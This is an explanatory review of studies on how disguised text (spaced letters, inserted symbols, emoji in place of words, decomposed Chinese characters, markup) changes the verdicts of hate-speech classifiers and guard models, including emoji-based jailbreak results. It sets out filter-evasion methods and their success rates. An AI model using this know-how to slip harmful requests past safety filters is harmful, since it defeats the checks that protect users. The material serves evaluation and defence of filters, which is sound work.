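Researchers who study hate speech were testing words with spaces between their letters before guard models existed. *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of short test messages sorted by the skill they require, includes hateful messages with a word spaced out this way. Two classifiers recognised 43.9% and 37.6% of these messages as hateful.

ChatGPT did much better on a multilingual version of the collection. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), it recognised at least 85.6% of the messages with added spaces in each of ten languages, and all of them in five. However, these messages were all hateful, and ChatGPT tended to over-flag. It correctly labelled messages that quoted hate speech to condemn it no more than 41% of the time in any language, and only 1.4% of the time in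 one. Its results on spaced words probably reflect both better reading and over-flagging, but the test cannot separate the two.

More recently, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, altered comments from a large English collection in nine ways, with 1,294 test comments for each. One alteration inserted symbols into words. Two widely used commercial services, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, labelled 77.2% and 66.2% of these comments correctly. Seven other detectors scored between 51% and 70%, and the lowest scores are close to what guessing would achieve if half the comments were toxic.

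Kang and colleagues do not list the scores on unaltered text, but they give each detector's average relative drop over the nine alterations. These drops imply that Perspective scored about 87% on unaltered comments and OpenAI's service about 84%. Inserted symbols therefore lowered Perspective's accuracy by roughly ten percentage points and that of OpenAI's service by about 17. Accuracy here covers both toxic and harmless comments, so the decline could come from missed toxic comments, false alarms or both. The tests also concerned rude comments, not requests to a chatbot.

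### Newer guard models in Russian and Polish

In September 2026, the company HiveTraceLab published *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), which compares guard models, including several current ones. The paper tests them on Russian requests in plain form and after eight alterations, including inserted symbols, random capitals, Latin spelling, text typed with the wrong keyboard layout and informal rewording. The table gives rates in percent for nine of the models, with the eight alterations pooled.

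| Model | Misses, plain | Misses, altered | False alarms, plain | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12 | 31 | 3 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 10 | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43 | 38 | 2 | 8 |
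| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38 | 16 | 7 | 24 |

Newer models also miss more requests when the text is altered. All seven models above the Llama Guard rows missed at least one and a half times as many altered requests as plain ones, with Qwen3Guard 0.6B at exactly that ratio. Within the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard families, the larger models missed fewer altered requests.

The Llama Guard models, by contrast, missed fewer harmful requests after the alterations. Llama Guard 4's miss rate fell from 38% to 16%. Both conditions used the same 345 harmful requests, so the alterations must have changed its verdicts. Garbling probably doesn't usually make a request easier to understand, so the model is more likely reacting to the odd text, as the Granite models seem to do with full stops.

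Its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%, which fits this explanation but is weaker evidence than it looks. The 7% comes from 4,234 unaltered safe requests, while the 24% comes from only 450 requests, each altered in eight ways. Those 450 share their topics with the harmful requests and are harder to judge. Even unaltered, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of them, compared with 1.6% of the full set. Some of the rise in every model's false alarms must therefore come from the harder requests.

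Oblakov and colleagues report results for each alteration separately only for their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Inserted symbols raised its miss rate from 4.1% to 9.9%. On the 450 harder requests, its false alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 8.4%. The model is fairly small, but it had already been trained on 6,474 examples with inserted symbols. Informal rewording, which needs no strange characters, raised the miss rate to 30.7%. The researchers also trained the model on text with invisible characters but did not test it on such text.

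These results come from a company testing its own product against competitors, on requests that it wrote and used during development, so the comparison may favour HiveTraceGuard-Pro. It also disadvantages the Llama Guard models, since Russian is not one of the eight languages Llama Guard 3 supports.

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) made 1 to 20 random changes to each of 900 Polish texts, most of them chatbot answers rather than prompts. The changes were a mix of typing errors, lost accents, scanning errors and inserted or deleted characters. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.840 to 0.753 for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 0.924 to 0.882 for PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard model.

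Even GPT-4.1, a strong general-purpose model, dropped from 0.812 to 0.559 in this test, with only the titles of the harm categories to guide it. The much weaker GPT-4.1-nano rose slightly, from 0.690 to 0.703. The best performer was a small classifier based on HerBERT, a Polish language model. It had been trained on unaltered Polish examples and slipped only from 0.927 to 0.913. Familiarity with the language may therefore matter more than size. But because Krasnodębska and colleagues mixed the changes at random, their scores don't isolate the effect of stray characters or of broken words.

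### Line breaks, columns and markup

There is much less evidence on layout than on spacing. None of these tests put a line break, a table cell or an HTML tag inside a harmful word. The results for split words are the closest substitute, but they may not apply exactly, because a line break is a different token from a space and a guard model may treat the two halves as separate list items.

*VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) tested vertical writing directly, but on older classifiers that sort text by topic, sentiment and similar labels. Vertical writing sharply reduced their accuracy, although people classified the altered film reviews almost as accurately as the originals.

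Two tests from October 2026 changed the formatting around the words but not the words themselves. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) studied prompt-injection detectors, which look for instructions planted in text that an AI agent will read. He gave them harmless passages from README files, the introductory pages of software projects. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 24.6% of the passages with their original HTML tables, links and badges, but only 5.6% after he removed the markup. For a detector from the company Protect AI, the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

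Field names had a similar effect. AI agents often receive information as a list of fields, each with a name and a value. Removing the names cut PIGuard's false alarm rate on one set of harmless records from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of planted instructions it caught stayed at about 74%. This is good evidence that the format caused many of the false alarms.

In the other test, *ToolRosetta* (2026) presented the same actions in different programming notations to guard models that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. TS-Guard, which was trained on examples written in JSON, had a false alarm rate of 7.8% on one set of tasks. The rate rose to 29% when the same actions were written as shell commands, the kind a user types into a terminal. TS-Guard also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the unsafe actions, but the extra false alarms outweighed this gain. Its balanced accuracy,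 the average of the shares of safe and unsafe actions it labelled correctly, fell from 0.903 to 0.829.

To check that the change of notation was responsible, the researchers included a control version with the same wrapping text around each action. TS-Guard changed its verdict on shell commands 15.6 percentage points more often than on the control. Python code, another notation, raised the false alarm rate by only 5.3 points. Four of the five specialised guard models in the study were unstable in this way.

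Large general-purpose models were much steadier as guards. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every notation, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed just one more of the 352 unsafe actions. But shell commands raised Claude's false alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points, and on a second set of tasks they raised Gemini's by 3.4.

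## Tests with emoji in place of words

None of the guard model tests above replaced words with emoji. In some studies that did, researchers checked whether a classifier labelled messages correctly. In others, they sent requests directly to a language model and checked whether it refused. No study described here sent the same messages through a filter and then on to a target model, so the failure rate of one can't be used as the failure rate of the other.

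### Hateful messages in English

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HatemojiCheck, a test suite of 3,930 short English statements. The suite tests classifiers for social media comments, not filters for prompts, but its design isolates the effect of an emoji well. The researchers built the statements from templates, filling each with one of six groups, such as women or disabled people. In some statements an emoji replaced the group's name, and in others it replaced a threatening verb or an insulting description. Some statements had two of these replacements.

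They then made small changes to the hateful statements. In one variant, they replaced the emoji with the corresponding words. In another, they changed the target to something harmless to dislike, as in "I hate 🍕", and in a third, they made the message friendly. Three annotators labelled every statement, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

Kirk and colleagues ran the suite on Google's Perspective API and counted a statement as hateful if the API scored it above 50% for attacks on identity. Two years later, *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* repeated the test with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of hateful statements missed.

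| What the emoji replaced | Perspective, emoji | Perspective, words | ChatGPT, emoji | ChatGPT, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the group | 86 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Insulting description | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of these, or one and a threatening verb | 100 | 3 | 26 | 8 |

Perspective recognised nearly all the statements written in words but missed 86% of those in which an emoji stood for the group. The two sets have 120 statements each and differ only in that substitution, so the emoji must have caused the misses.

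Perspective caught 94% of the statements in which an emoji replaced a threatening verb, but it also flagged 80% of the statements in which a friendly emoji replaced the verb and 75% of those in which a friendly emoji replaced the insult. Its scores apparently depended on the name of the group rather than the emoji, which also explains why it failed when an emoji replaced the name.

ChatGPT did much better, though it still missed about a quarter of the statements with two replacements. It also wrongly flagged many statements as hateful, including 30% of those in which a friendly emoji replaced a verb and 60% of those that used an emoji to threaten people such as bigots, who are not a protected group under the test's definition of hate speech. It made the same mistake with about half of the messages that objected to slurs and were written partly in emoji.

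A filter that can read emoji can also be misled by them. When a cheerful emoji followed a hateful statement written in plain words, ChatGPT's miss rate rose from 1% to 36%. Perspective missed 7% with or without the emoji, probably because it gave the emoji little weight. This test added an emoji instead of replacing a word with one, but a customer could do both in the same message.

Kirk and colleagues also trained new classifiers on messages that annotators wrote to fool the previous version. The new classifiers missed 17% of the statements with an emoji in place of the group, and between 21% and 30% of those with two replacements. They flagged about a quarter of the statements with a friendly emoji in place of a verb, while Perspective flagged 80%. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 or so emoji messages, so the older classifiers' trouble with emoji was in large part due to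 a lack of examples.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Perspective may have changed since 2021, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The test statements are also short, invented and deliberately clear. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a good score on such a test shows only that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses. The classifier may still fail on longer messages, other languages or emoji outside the suite.

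### Chinese posts and emoji chosen for their sound

Chinese writers often choose an emoji because its name sounds like the word they want, as an English writer might use 🐝 for "be". *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) included this wordplay in a test of 4,582 posts, half of them offensive. A program replaced keywords with emoji until about 30% of the characters in each post had changed. It used an emoji with the right meaning if it found one, and otherwise one with a similar sound.

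The researchers measured performance with the macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. With Chinese instructions asking it to classify the posts, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.796 to 0.754. With English instructions, it fell from 0.764 to 0.621. The posts were the same in both cases, so switching the single sentence of instructions from Chinese to English more than tripled the drop.

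The researchers trained three smaller models to detect offensive Chinese, and these models' scores fell by between 0.040 and 0.060 with Chinese instructions. The score of an older classifier, COLDetector, fell by only 0.010, but it started at just 0.625, so the small drop may reflect how weak its detection already was.

A keyword filter did worst on the plain posts, with a score of 0.300, probably because Xiao and colleagues deliberately included many inoffensive posts with swearwords. They report no score for this filter on the emoji version.

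It is hard to know how much of the decline comes from posts that people couldn't read either. Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% limit to keep the posts readable, and two active users of Chinese social media explained a few examples. In one, GPT-4o said that a string of emoji and the English word "house" had no clear context. The two users recognised it as an insult. Some of the emoji stood for their meaning, another stood for a sound, and "house" stood for two Chinese characters that sound roughly like it. In another example, GPT-4o misunderstood the post but gave it the right label, which a score based on labels counts as a success.

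In a later study, *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) dealt with some of these problems. They altered only the offensive terms in about 2,500 toxic posts. Four native speakers rated the results for readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded posts that scored below 3. The remaining emoji posts averaged 3.9. The table gives miss rates, in percent, for five of the nine models, with instructions in Chinese and in English.

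| Model | Chinese instructions, plain | Chinese instructions, emoji | English instructions, plain | English instructions, emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 8 | 29 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 27 | 23 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 41 | 29 | 53 |
| Qwen-turbo | 9 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 9 | 11 | 16 | 13 |

With instructions in Chinese, the emoji made little difference to two of the models but more than tripled o3-mini's miss rate. OpenAI built o3-mini to reason step by step before answering, so reasoning did not by itself solve the problem. A model's miss rate on plain posts also did not predict how well it handled emoji. With Chinese instructions, o3-mini, Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B all missed between 8% and 9% of the plain posts.

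English instructions doubled GPT-4o's miss rate on emoji posts, from 27% to 54%, while its miss rate on plain posts rose by only four percentage points. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' result. Anyone using a general-purpose model as a filter would therefore need to test the model together with its instructions, on both disguised and plain text.

The two steadiest models may have interpreted the emoji correctly, or they may have treated any emoji in the middle of a sentence as suspicious, as the Granite guard models seem to do with full stops. The researchers altered only the toxic posts, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

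### What happens when the emoji become words again

Cui and colleagues also measured how seven target models responded to 520 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). They repeated the experiment three times and reported the share of answers rated 5.

The emoji versions of the requests also differed from the originals in wording. A harmless equivalent would be changing "Please add pineapple to my pizza" to "One pizza with 🍍, thanks". If a chatbot refused the first and accepted the second, either the emoji or the new wording could be the reason. Cui and colleagues therefore tested a third version with the emoji turned back into words, as in "One pizza with pineapple, thanks".

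The first three columns of figures give the percentage of extremely harmful answers. The last column shows how much of the increase from the original to the emoji version remained after the emoji were turned back into words. For GPT-4o, 14.0 of the 65.8 points remained, or 21%.

| Model | Original request | Emoji turned back into words | Emoji version | Share of the rise that remained in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
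| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 14.0 | 65.8 | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 16.3 | 47.5 | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7 | 55.2 | 65.2 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0 | 42.8 | 64.0 | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 28.5 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 16.3 | 40.2 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 76% |

For GPT-4o, most of the effect depended on the emoji. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly as many extremely harmful answers to the version in words as to the emoji version, so the rewording explains most of the effect in that model, as it does in Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Qwen model. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate of such answers rose 57.5 points from the original requests to the emoji versions, and the emoji added 10 of those points. Without the version in words, researchers would have attributed the whole rise to emoji.

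This way of dividing up the effect is only approximate. The words that replace an emoji may be milder than those in the original request, which would make the model less likely to refuse. Some of the apparent effect of rewording may then come from the milder vocabulary. Emoji may also work better in some sentences than in others. Cui and colleagues' 100 pairs of requests, described above, avoid these problems but don't measure how often a harmful answer follows.

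The ratings are also uncertain because GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own, and a different judge might have drawn the line for "extremely harmful" elsewhere. A systematic error in the ratings would change the percentages in every column, but it could produce a gap as wide as GPT-4o's only if it affected the three versions differently. The seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how often current models fail.

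### Fifty prompts and four models

In August 2026, *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026) reported a test of 50 harmful prompts containing emoji on four older open models, but the results were not new. *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Gopinadh and Hussain, 2026) had reported the same figures in January, with the number of responses in each category. A response counted as successful if it contained restricted content, partial if it was ambiguous, and failed if the model refused or answered something irrelevant.

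| Model | Successful | Partial | Failed | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 18 | 29 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The confidence intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method, show the range of underlying rates that fit the results reasonably well. All four intervals overlap. Qwen 2 gave no restricted content in 50 attempts, but it could still do so for as many as about one in 14 prompts of the same kind. The January paper's description of "complete resistance" is therefore too strong.

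Both papers report a statistically significant difference between the models (chi-square = 32.94, p < 0.001). A chi-square test compares the observed counts with those expected if every model behaved alike. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large by chance if the models did behave alike, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

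The reported test covers all three categories of response, so even if correct, its result would not show that the success rates differ. The four models had 5, 5, 3 and 0 successes, a total of 13 in 200 responses. If they were equally vulnerable, each would be expected to have 3.25 successes and 46.75 other responses. A chi-squared test against these expected counts gives a statistic of about 5.5 and a p-value near 0.14. The test is rough with expected counts this small, but an exact comparison of the most extreme pair, five successes against none, still gives a p-value of about 0.06.

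The reported figure doesn't match the published counts either. A chi-square test on all three categories in the table gives about 9.4, with a p-value of about 0.15. The reported compliance rates for Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama are also lower than the counts imply. Both papers count partial and failed responses as compliant, which would make Gemma 2 compliant in 90% of cases, but they report 66%. The two papers may have used different sets of labels for different calculations, but neither explains the mismatch.

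Even with correct statistics, the test could not show what emoji contribute, because it did not include the same prompts in plain words. The models might have given restricted answers to those just as often, or more often. The "failed" category also combines refusals with irrelevant answers. If the pizza chain's chatbot replied to an order for 🍍 with a recipe for fruit salad, the test would count that as "failed", just like "Sorry, we don't serve pineapple", although only the refusal shows that the model recognised a forbidden request.

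Gopinadh and Hussain first sorted responses by keywords and then checked them by hand. The keywords for a successful response included "harm" and "attack", which can easily occur in a refusal, so the results depend heavily on the manual check. They acknowledge that some responses were hard to classify.

The success rate for Llama 3 8B was 6%, while Cui and colleagues found that a model of the same name and size gave extremely harmful answers to 28.5% of their emoji requests. The two tests used different prompts and judged the answers differently. Either difference could explain the gap, so neither figure should be read as the general rate at which emoji get past the model's refusals.

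### Why emoji are hard to label

All these tests need a correct label for each message, but an emoji often has no fixed meaning. Częstochowska, Gligorić and colleagues (2022), in *On the Context-Free Ambiguity of Emoji*, showed people 1,289 emoji without surrounding text and collected 30 one-word descriptions of each. Everyone agreed on only 16. For 55 others, the descriptions varied as much as descriptions picked at random from the whole collection.

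Symbols from systems that not everyone knows, such as zodiac signs and Chinese characters, were the most ambiguous. A classifier's developers may therefore agree on a label that users in another country would find wrong. *Human vs. LMMs* (2024) found that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, also interpreted emoji differently from people, and suggested that too little cultural variety in the training data could be part of the reason.

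An emoji's official name doesn't always match what people use it to mean. Kirk and colleagues found that Twitter users commonly used the emoji for a person wearing a turban to mean a Muslim, although its Unicode description mentions no religion. A program that replaced the emoji with its name would lose this meaning, which matters for detecting hate speech, and would also miss emoji chosen for their sound, as in "rice bunny".

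People usually work out what an emoji means from the rest of the conversation. In *EMODIS*, Huang, Yu and Yi (2025) tested whether language models could do the same. They wrote 1,000 sentences, each with an ambiguous emoji, and gave each sentence two different contexts. If someone sends a friend a peach emoji after a discussion of summer fruit, it probably means a peach, but if they have been flirting, it probably means something else.

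People gave the right meaning in both contexts for more than 88% of the sentences, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4, 48.0% for Gemini 2.5 and 36.7% for DeepSeek-V3. When Huang and colleagues counted each context separately, GPT-4 scored 75.2%. A model with that score would get both contexts right for about 57% of the sentences if its successes in the two were unrelated, which is close to GPT-4's actual figure. The gap between GPT-4's two scores is therefore normal, and it is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' view that models guess and then fail to change their answer when the context changes. The models' lower scores still show that they misread many emoji that people understood.

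Accuracy also varied with the kind of context. Gemini 2.5 got both meanings right for 63.1% of the sentences that depended on the timing of events, but for only 28.5% of those that depended on social intent, such as whether a gesture was friendly or patronising. Social intent can also determine whether a message that a filter checks is a joke or a threat.

Emoji also have innocent uses, which limits how much a filter can infer from the emoji alone. For *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025), Zhou, Xiao and colleagues collected 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019 and had GPT-4 label the role of every emoji in them. Few of the emoji were offensive in themselves. Most made an offensive tweet harsher, softened it or had nothing to do with the offence, and many appeared in all three roles.

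The researchers then took emoji that were common in these tweets, collected 1,000 tweets containing each one, and had GPT-4o decide which were offensive. They classed an emoji as highly associated with offence if more than 30% of its tweets were offensive. If a filter blocked every tweet containing an emoji just above that threshold, almost 70% of the tweets it blocked would be inoffensive. GPT-4o may itself misread emoji, so the percentages are approximate.

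Training a classifier to expect disguises can make it flag more harmless posts. When Yang, Cui and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples of disguised toxic posts, its miss rate on emoji posts fell from 27% to 5%, but its false alarm rate on harmless posts rose from 2.7% to 30.6%. One wrongly flagged post used emoji as slang for "awesome" to praise a man for running five kilometres every day. The writer joked that his own leg, also written as an emoji, would break if he tried it, and the model treated the broken leg as offensive.

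## Paired tests: misreading or misjudging

When a filter lets a disguised order for pineapple through, it may have failed to recognize the word, or it may have recognized the word and classified the order as acceptable. Better text preparation could fix only the first fault. A tester first has to establish that the disguise caused the miss, and the best way is to use matched pairs, running the same message through the filter in plain and disguised form.

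### The same order twice

Suppose the pizza chain sends its filter 100 plain orders for pineapple and 100 dotted ones, and the filter misses 12 of the plain orders and 22 of the dotted ones. If different customers wrote the two batches, the dotted orders may have been harder to recognise even without the dots, perhaps because more of them asked for "a Hawaiian". Even if the batches were equally hard and the dots had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

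Now suppose the chain sends the same 100 orders in both forms and gets the same totals. It can count the orders on which the filter's verdict changed. If the filter caught 11 orders only in plain form and one only with dots, that is strong evidence that the dots help orders get past the filter. If the dots had no effect, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

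The same totals could come from 34 changed verdicts, with the filter catching 22 orders only in plain form and 12 only with dots. Chance would produce a split like that about 12% of the time. The filter would look erratic, and it would be much less clear that the dots had helped orders get past it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a ten-point gap between two exam candidates means more if they sat the same paper. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing, but only 8 if it compares them problem by problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The same reasoning applies when comparing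 one filter's results on two versions of a prompt.

Pairing doesn't remove the variation in a model's answers to an identical prompt. Wang found that this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions that remains after pairing. Averaging repeated answers cuts the difference needed for a reliable result on HumanEval to between 2 and 4 points, so testers should send each version several times if a chain's guard model gives different verdicts on the same prompt.

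The two versions must also share their wording, since guard models can reverse a verdict after a harmless paraphrase, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found. Linguists have long used a similar method, comparing "minimal pairs", words that differ by a single sound, to show that the sound changes the meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) cites these pairs as a precedent for testing language models with small edits. In tests of disguises, however, the edit should leave the meaning unchanged.

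### Chinese characters taken apart

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) applied the paired design to Chinese text with altered character shapes. Many Chinese characters combine smaller parts. One method, decomposition, splits a character into these parts, so 加 ("add") is typed as the two characters 力 and 口. The other, cross-script substitution, uses look-alikes from other scripts, such as the Japanese カ and ロ.

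The benchmark doesn't cover emoji or layout changes, so its error rates don't apply to either. But typing 力口 for 加 splits a character much as "pine apple" splits "pineapple", so the results are more relevant to broken words than to emoji.

The researchers took 980 posts from three existing collections and labelled each as hostile towards a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too unclear to judge without context. Twelve general-purpose models then labelled the posts in both original and altered form. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no dedicated guard models. Within each comparison, the researchers kept the model, instructions and input format the same.

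Across 176,916 such comparisons, the alterations raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.7. Hostile and abusive posts counted as unsafe, and posts with the other two labels counted as safe. Each post appears in about 180 comparisons on average, so the result is less precise than the number of comparisons suggests. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole posts, which gave 95% intervals of 4.9 to 7.3 points for misses and 3.4 to 6.1 for false alarms.

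The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had originally got right, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because some wrong decisions became right. The results for each label imply an accuracy of about 50% on the original posts and 45% on the altered ones, so about 12% of all comparisons must have gone from right to wrong and about 7% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers, although the researchers used the most repeatable setting wherever a service allowed it.

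An accuracy of 50% on unaltered text is low, partly because the labels are debatable. Two annotators labelled every post independently, and their agreement was only modest before the researchers reconciled the differences. Models were also marked wrong for calling a hostile post abusive, which wouldn't matter in a filter that blocks both. Both versions of a post have the same label, even if it is doubtful, so the changes in accuracy are more reliable than the absolute scores. However, they measure only the added effect of the alterations, because some of the original posts already disguised words by their sound.

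Two annotators identified the original character in 99.1% of their attempts at 572 altered forms. They saw the characters one at a time, so this doesn't show how easily anyone could read a whole post written this way. In side-by-side comparisons, annotators preferred the look-alikes to the decomposed forms much more often than the reverse. Models reading text had more trouble with the look-alikes. In a balanced subset of 157 posts, they kept 76.2% of their correct decisions after cross-script substitution, compared with 83.6% after decomposition.

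### Which words the disguise covers

A customer trying to get a request for pineapple past a filter has reason to disguise "pineapple" but not "please". To test how much it matters which words are altered, Wang and colleagues marked the words that decided each post's label, such as an insult or the name of its target. They then altered only those words, only the rest of the post, or both.

| Words altered | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions kept |
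|---|---|---|
| Decisive words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| The rest only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Altering the decisive words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the rest. The gap barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for the share of characters changed, so the amount of altered text cannot explain it.

Whether intact surroundings help a model recover an altered word is less clear. Altering everything reduced accuracy by more than the two separate alterations combined (8.5 points against 6.5), which suggests that intact surroundings help. But it turned fewer correct decisions into wrong ones than the two combined (31.7% against 41.1%), which suggests the opposite.

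False alarms rose about as much when the alterations covered the decisive words (5.1 points) as when they covered the rest (4.8 points). Strange characters may therefore make a harmless post look suspicious even when its important words are intact, much as full stops inside keywords did for the Granite guard models. Altering everything did the most damage, so Bassani and Sanchez's tests, which altered every keyword, may overstate the effect of disguising a single word.

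### Reading, recovery and judgement

Wang and colleagues also tried to find where each answer went wrong. They asked the models to copy out the visible text, write down the intended message, briefly explain its meaning and choose a label. A program compared the copy with the text the model had received, then the intended message with the original post, then the label with the correct one. It sorted each answer by the first failure it found.

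The copy needed a text similarity score of 0.85 to pass, and the intended message needed 0.70. The table shows how stricter or looser pass marks change the sorting.

| Pass marks (copy / message) | Reading error | Recovery error | Judgement error | Correct throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.65 | 16.7% | 9.6% | 38.9% | 34.8% |
| 0.85 / 0.70 | 24.8% | 12.0% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.90 / 0.75 | 33.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 25.1% |

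Errors appeared at every stage under all three settings, but their proportions depended heavily on the pass marks. The share of reading errors doubled from the loosest pass marks to the strictest.

A model can also misread a post or reconstruct it wrongly and still label it correctly. Models labelled about 45% of the altered posts correctly, but only 30.4% of answers were correct throughout at the middle setting. About 15% of answers must therefore have had the right label despite a faulty copy or reconstruction. A model can reach the right label by understanding a few words or by guessing.

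Similarity scores can hide the opposite problem. If a chatbot reconstructed "Please add pineapple to my pizza" as "Please add apple to my pizza", about 85% of the letters would match, and the answer would pass the recovery check even though the crucial word was wrong. Something similar happened in one of the paper's examples of a judgement error. GPT-5.5 copied the altered characters unchanged into the space for the intended message, then called a hostile post benign. The program counted this as successful recovery followed by bad judgement, but the model may never have decoded the post.

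The written answers also can't show how a model reached its label. A model might recover a word internally without writing it down, or write a plausible reconstruction that played no part in the decision. The 32.8% share of judgement errors includes posts that the models would have mislabelled without any alteration, so it doesn't measure how the disguise affected their judgement.

### Warnings and images

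A warning should help if models fail because they don't expect disguised text. Wang and colleagues added a warning to the instructions, with a list of common disguises and a reminder that disguise is not itself a violation. On the balanced subset, the share of correct decisions that models kept rose from 83.6% to 84.6% for decomposed characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes.

The average gains were larger when the whole post was altered, at 3.4 and 4.1 points, but models differed widely. The next table shows what percentage of their correct decisions six of the models kept on fully altered posts.

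| Model | Decomposed | Decomposed, with warning | Look-alikes | Look-alikes, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 97.2 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2 | 91.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2 | 76.2 | 48.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9 | 75.8 | 43.3 | 53.5 |

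The warning helped most with models that had done badly and did not help the two Gemini models, which had little room to improve. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 against one alteration and apparently hurt it against the other, though with only 157 posts a difference of a few points could be chance. Model size did not predict the results. Intern-S1-Pro, with a trillion parameters, kept far fewer decisions than Intern-S2 Preview, which has 35 billion and kept 82.0% and 66.3% without a warning.

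For the two Intern models, the researchers also tried adding examples of altered characters to the warning. The examples made the warning less effective on fully altered text, perhaps because they drew attention to particular characters and away from the general advice.

Showing the post as an image bypasses the text tokeniser and preserves the shapes a person would see. For the ten models that accept images, the share of correct decisions kept rose from 76.1% to 80.7% for look-alikes but fell from 82.6% to 78.1% for decomposed characters. A look-alike still resembles the original character in a picture, whereas a character split into parts still has to be put back together. In the Intern models, changing the typeface helped with some combinations of alteration and instructions and hurt with others.

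### When a broken word looks like caution

SinoGlyphBench counts an unreadable answer to a harmful post as a miss. Many other tests count any answer without harmful content as safe, so a model can do well on them even when it has misunderstood the question.

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, August 2026) describes a possible case. The researchers asked five models to explain 53 Bangla insults to a student who had been called each one, then checked whether each answer gave the right meaning and whether it repeated the insult. Putting spaces between the characters cut correct explanations from 89.1% to 76.2% and repetition from 92.8% to 68.7%.

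Repetition is a doubtful measure of harm here, since a helpful explanation of a word will often include it. It also does not measure whether an input filter would block the word. By the study's own standard, though, the spaces made the models look safer. Habib and colleagues read the answers, concluded that the models had failed to understand the broken words, and called the improvement a "containment mirage". They blamed the tokenisers but did not test that explanation separately.

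Misunderstanding probably explains part of the change, but the detailed results don't show that it explains all of it. One model, gpt-oss-120b, explained 79.2% of the Bangla insults correctly with or without spaces, yet repeated them much less often when they had spaces. After the change, the five models still explained 87.5% of the English insults correctly but repeated only 45.3%, so at least 42% of the English answers explained the insult without repeating it. The models may have been less likely to copy an odd string, or may have recognised the word and avoided it.

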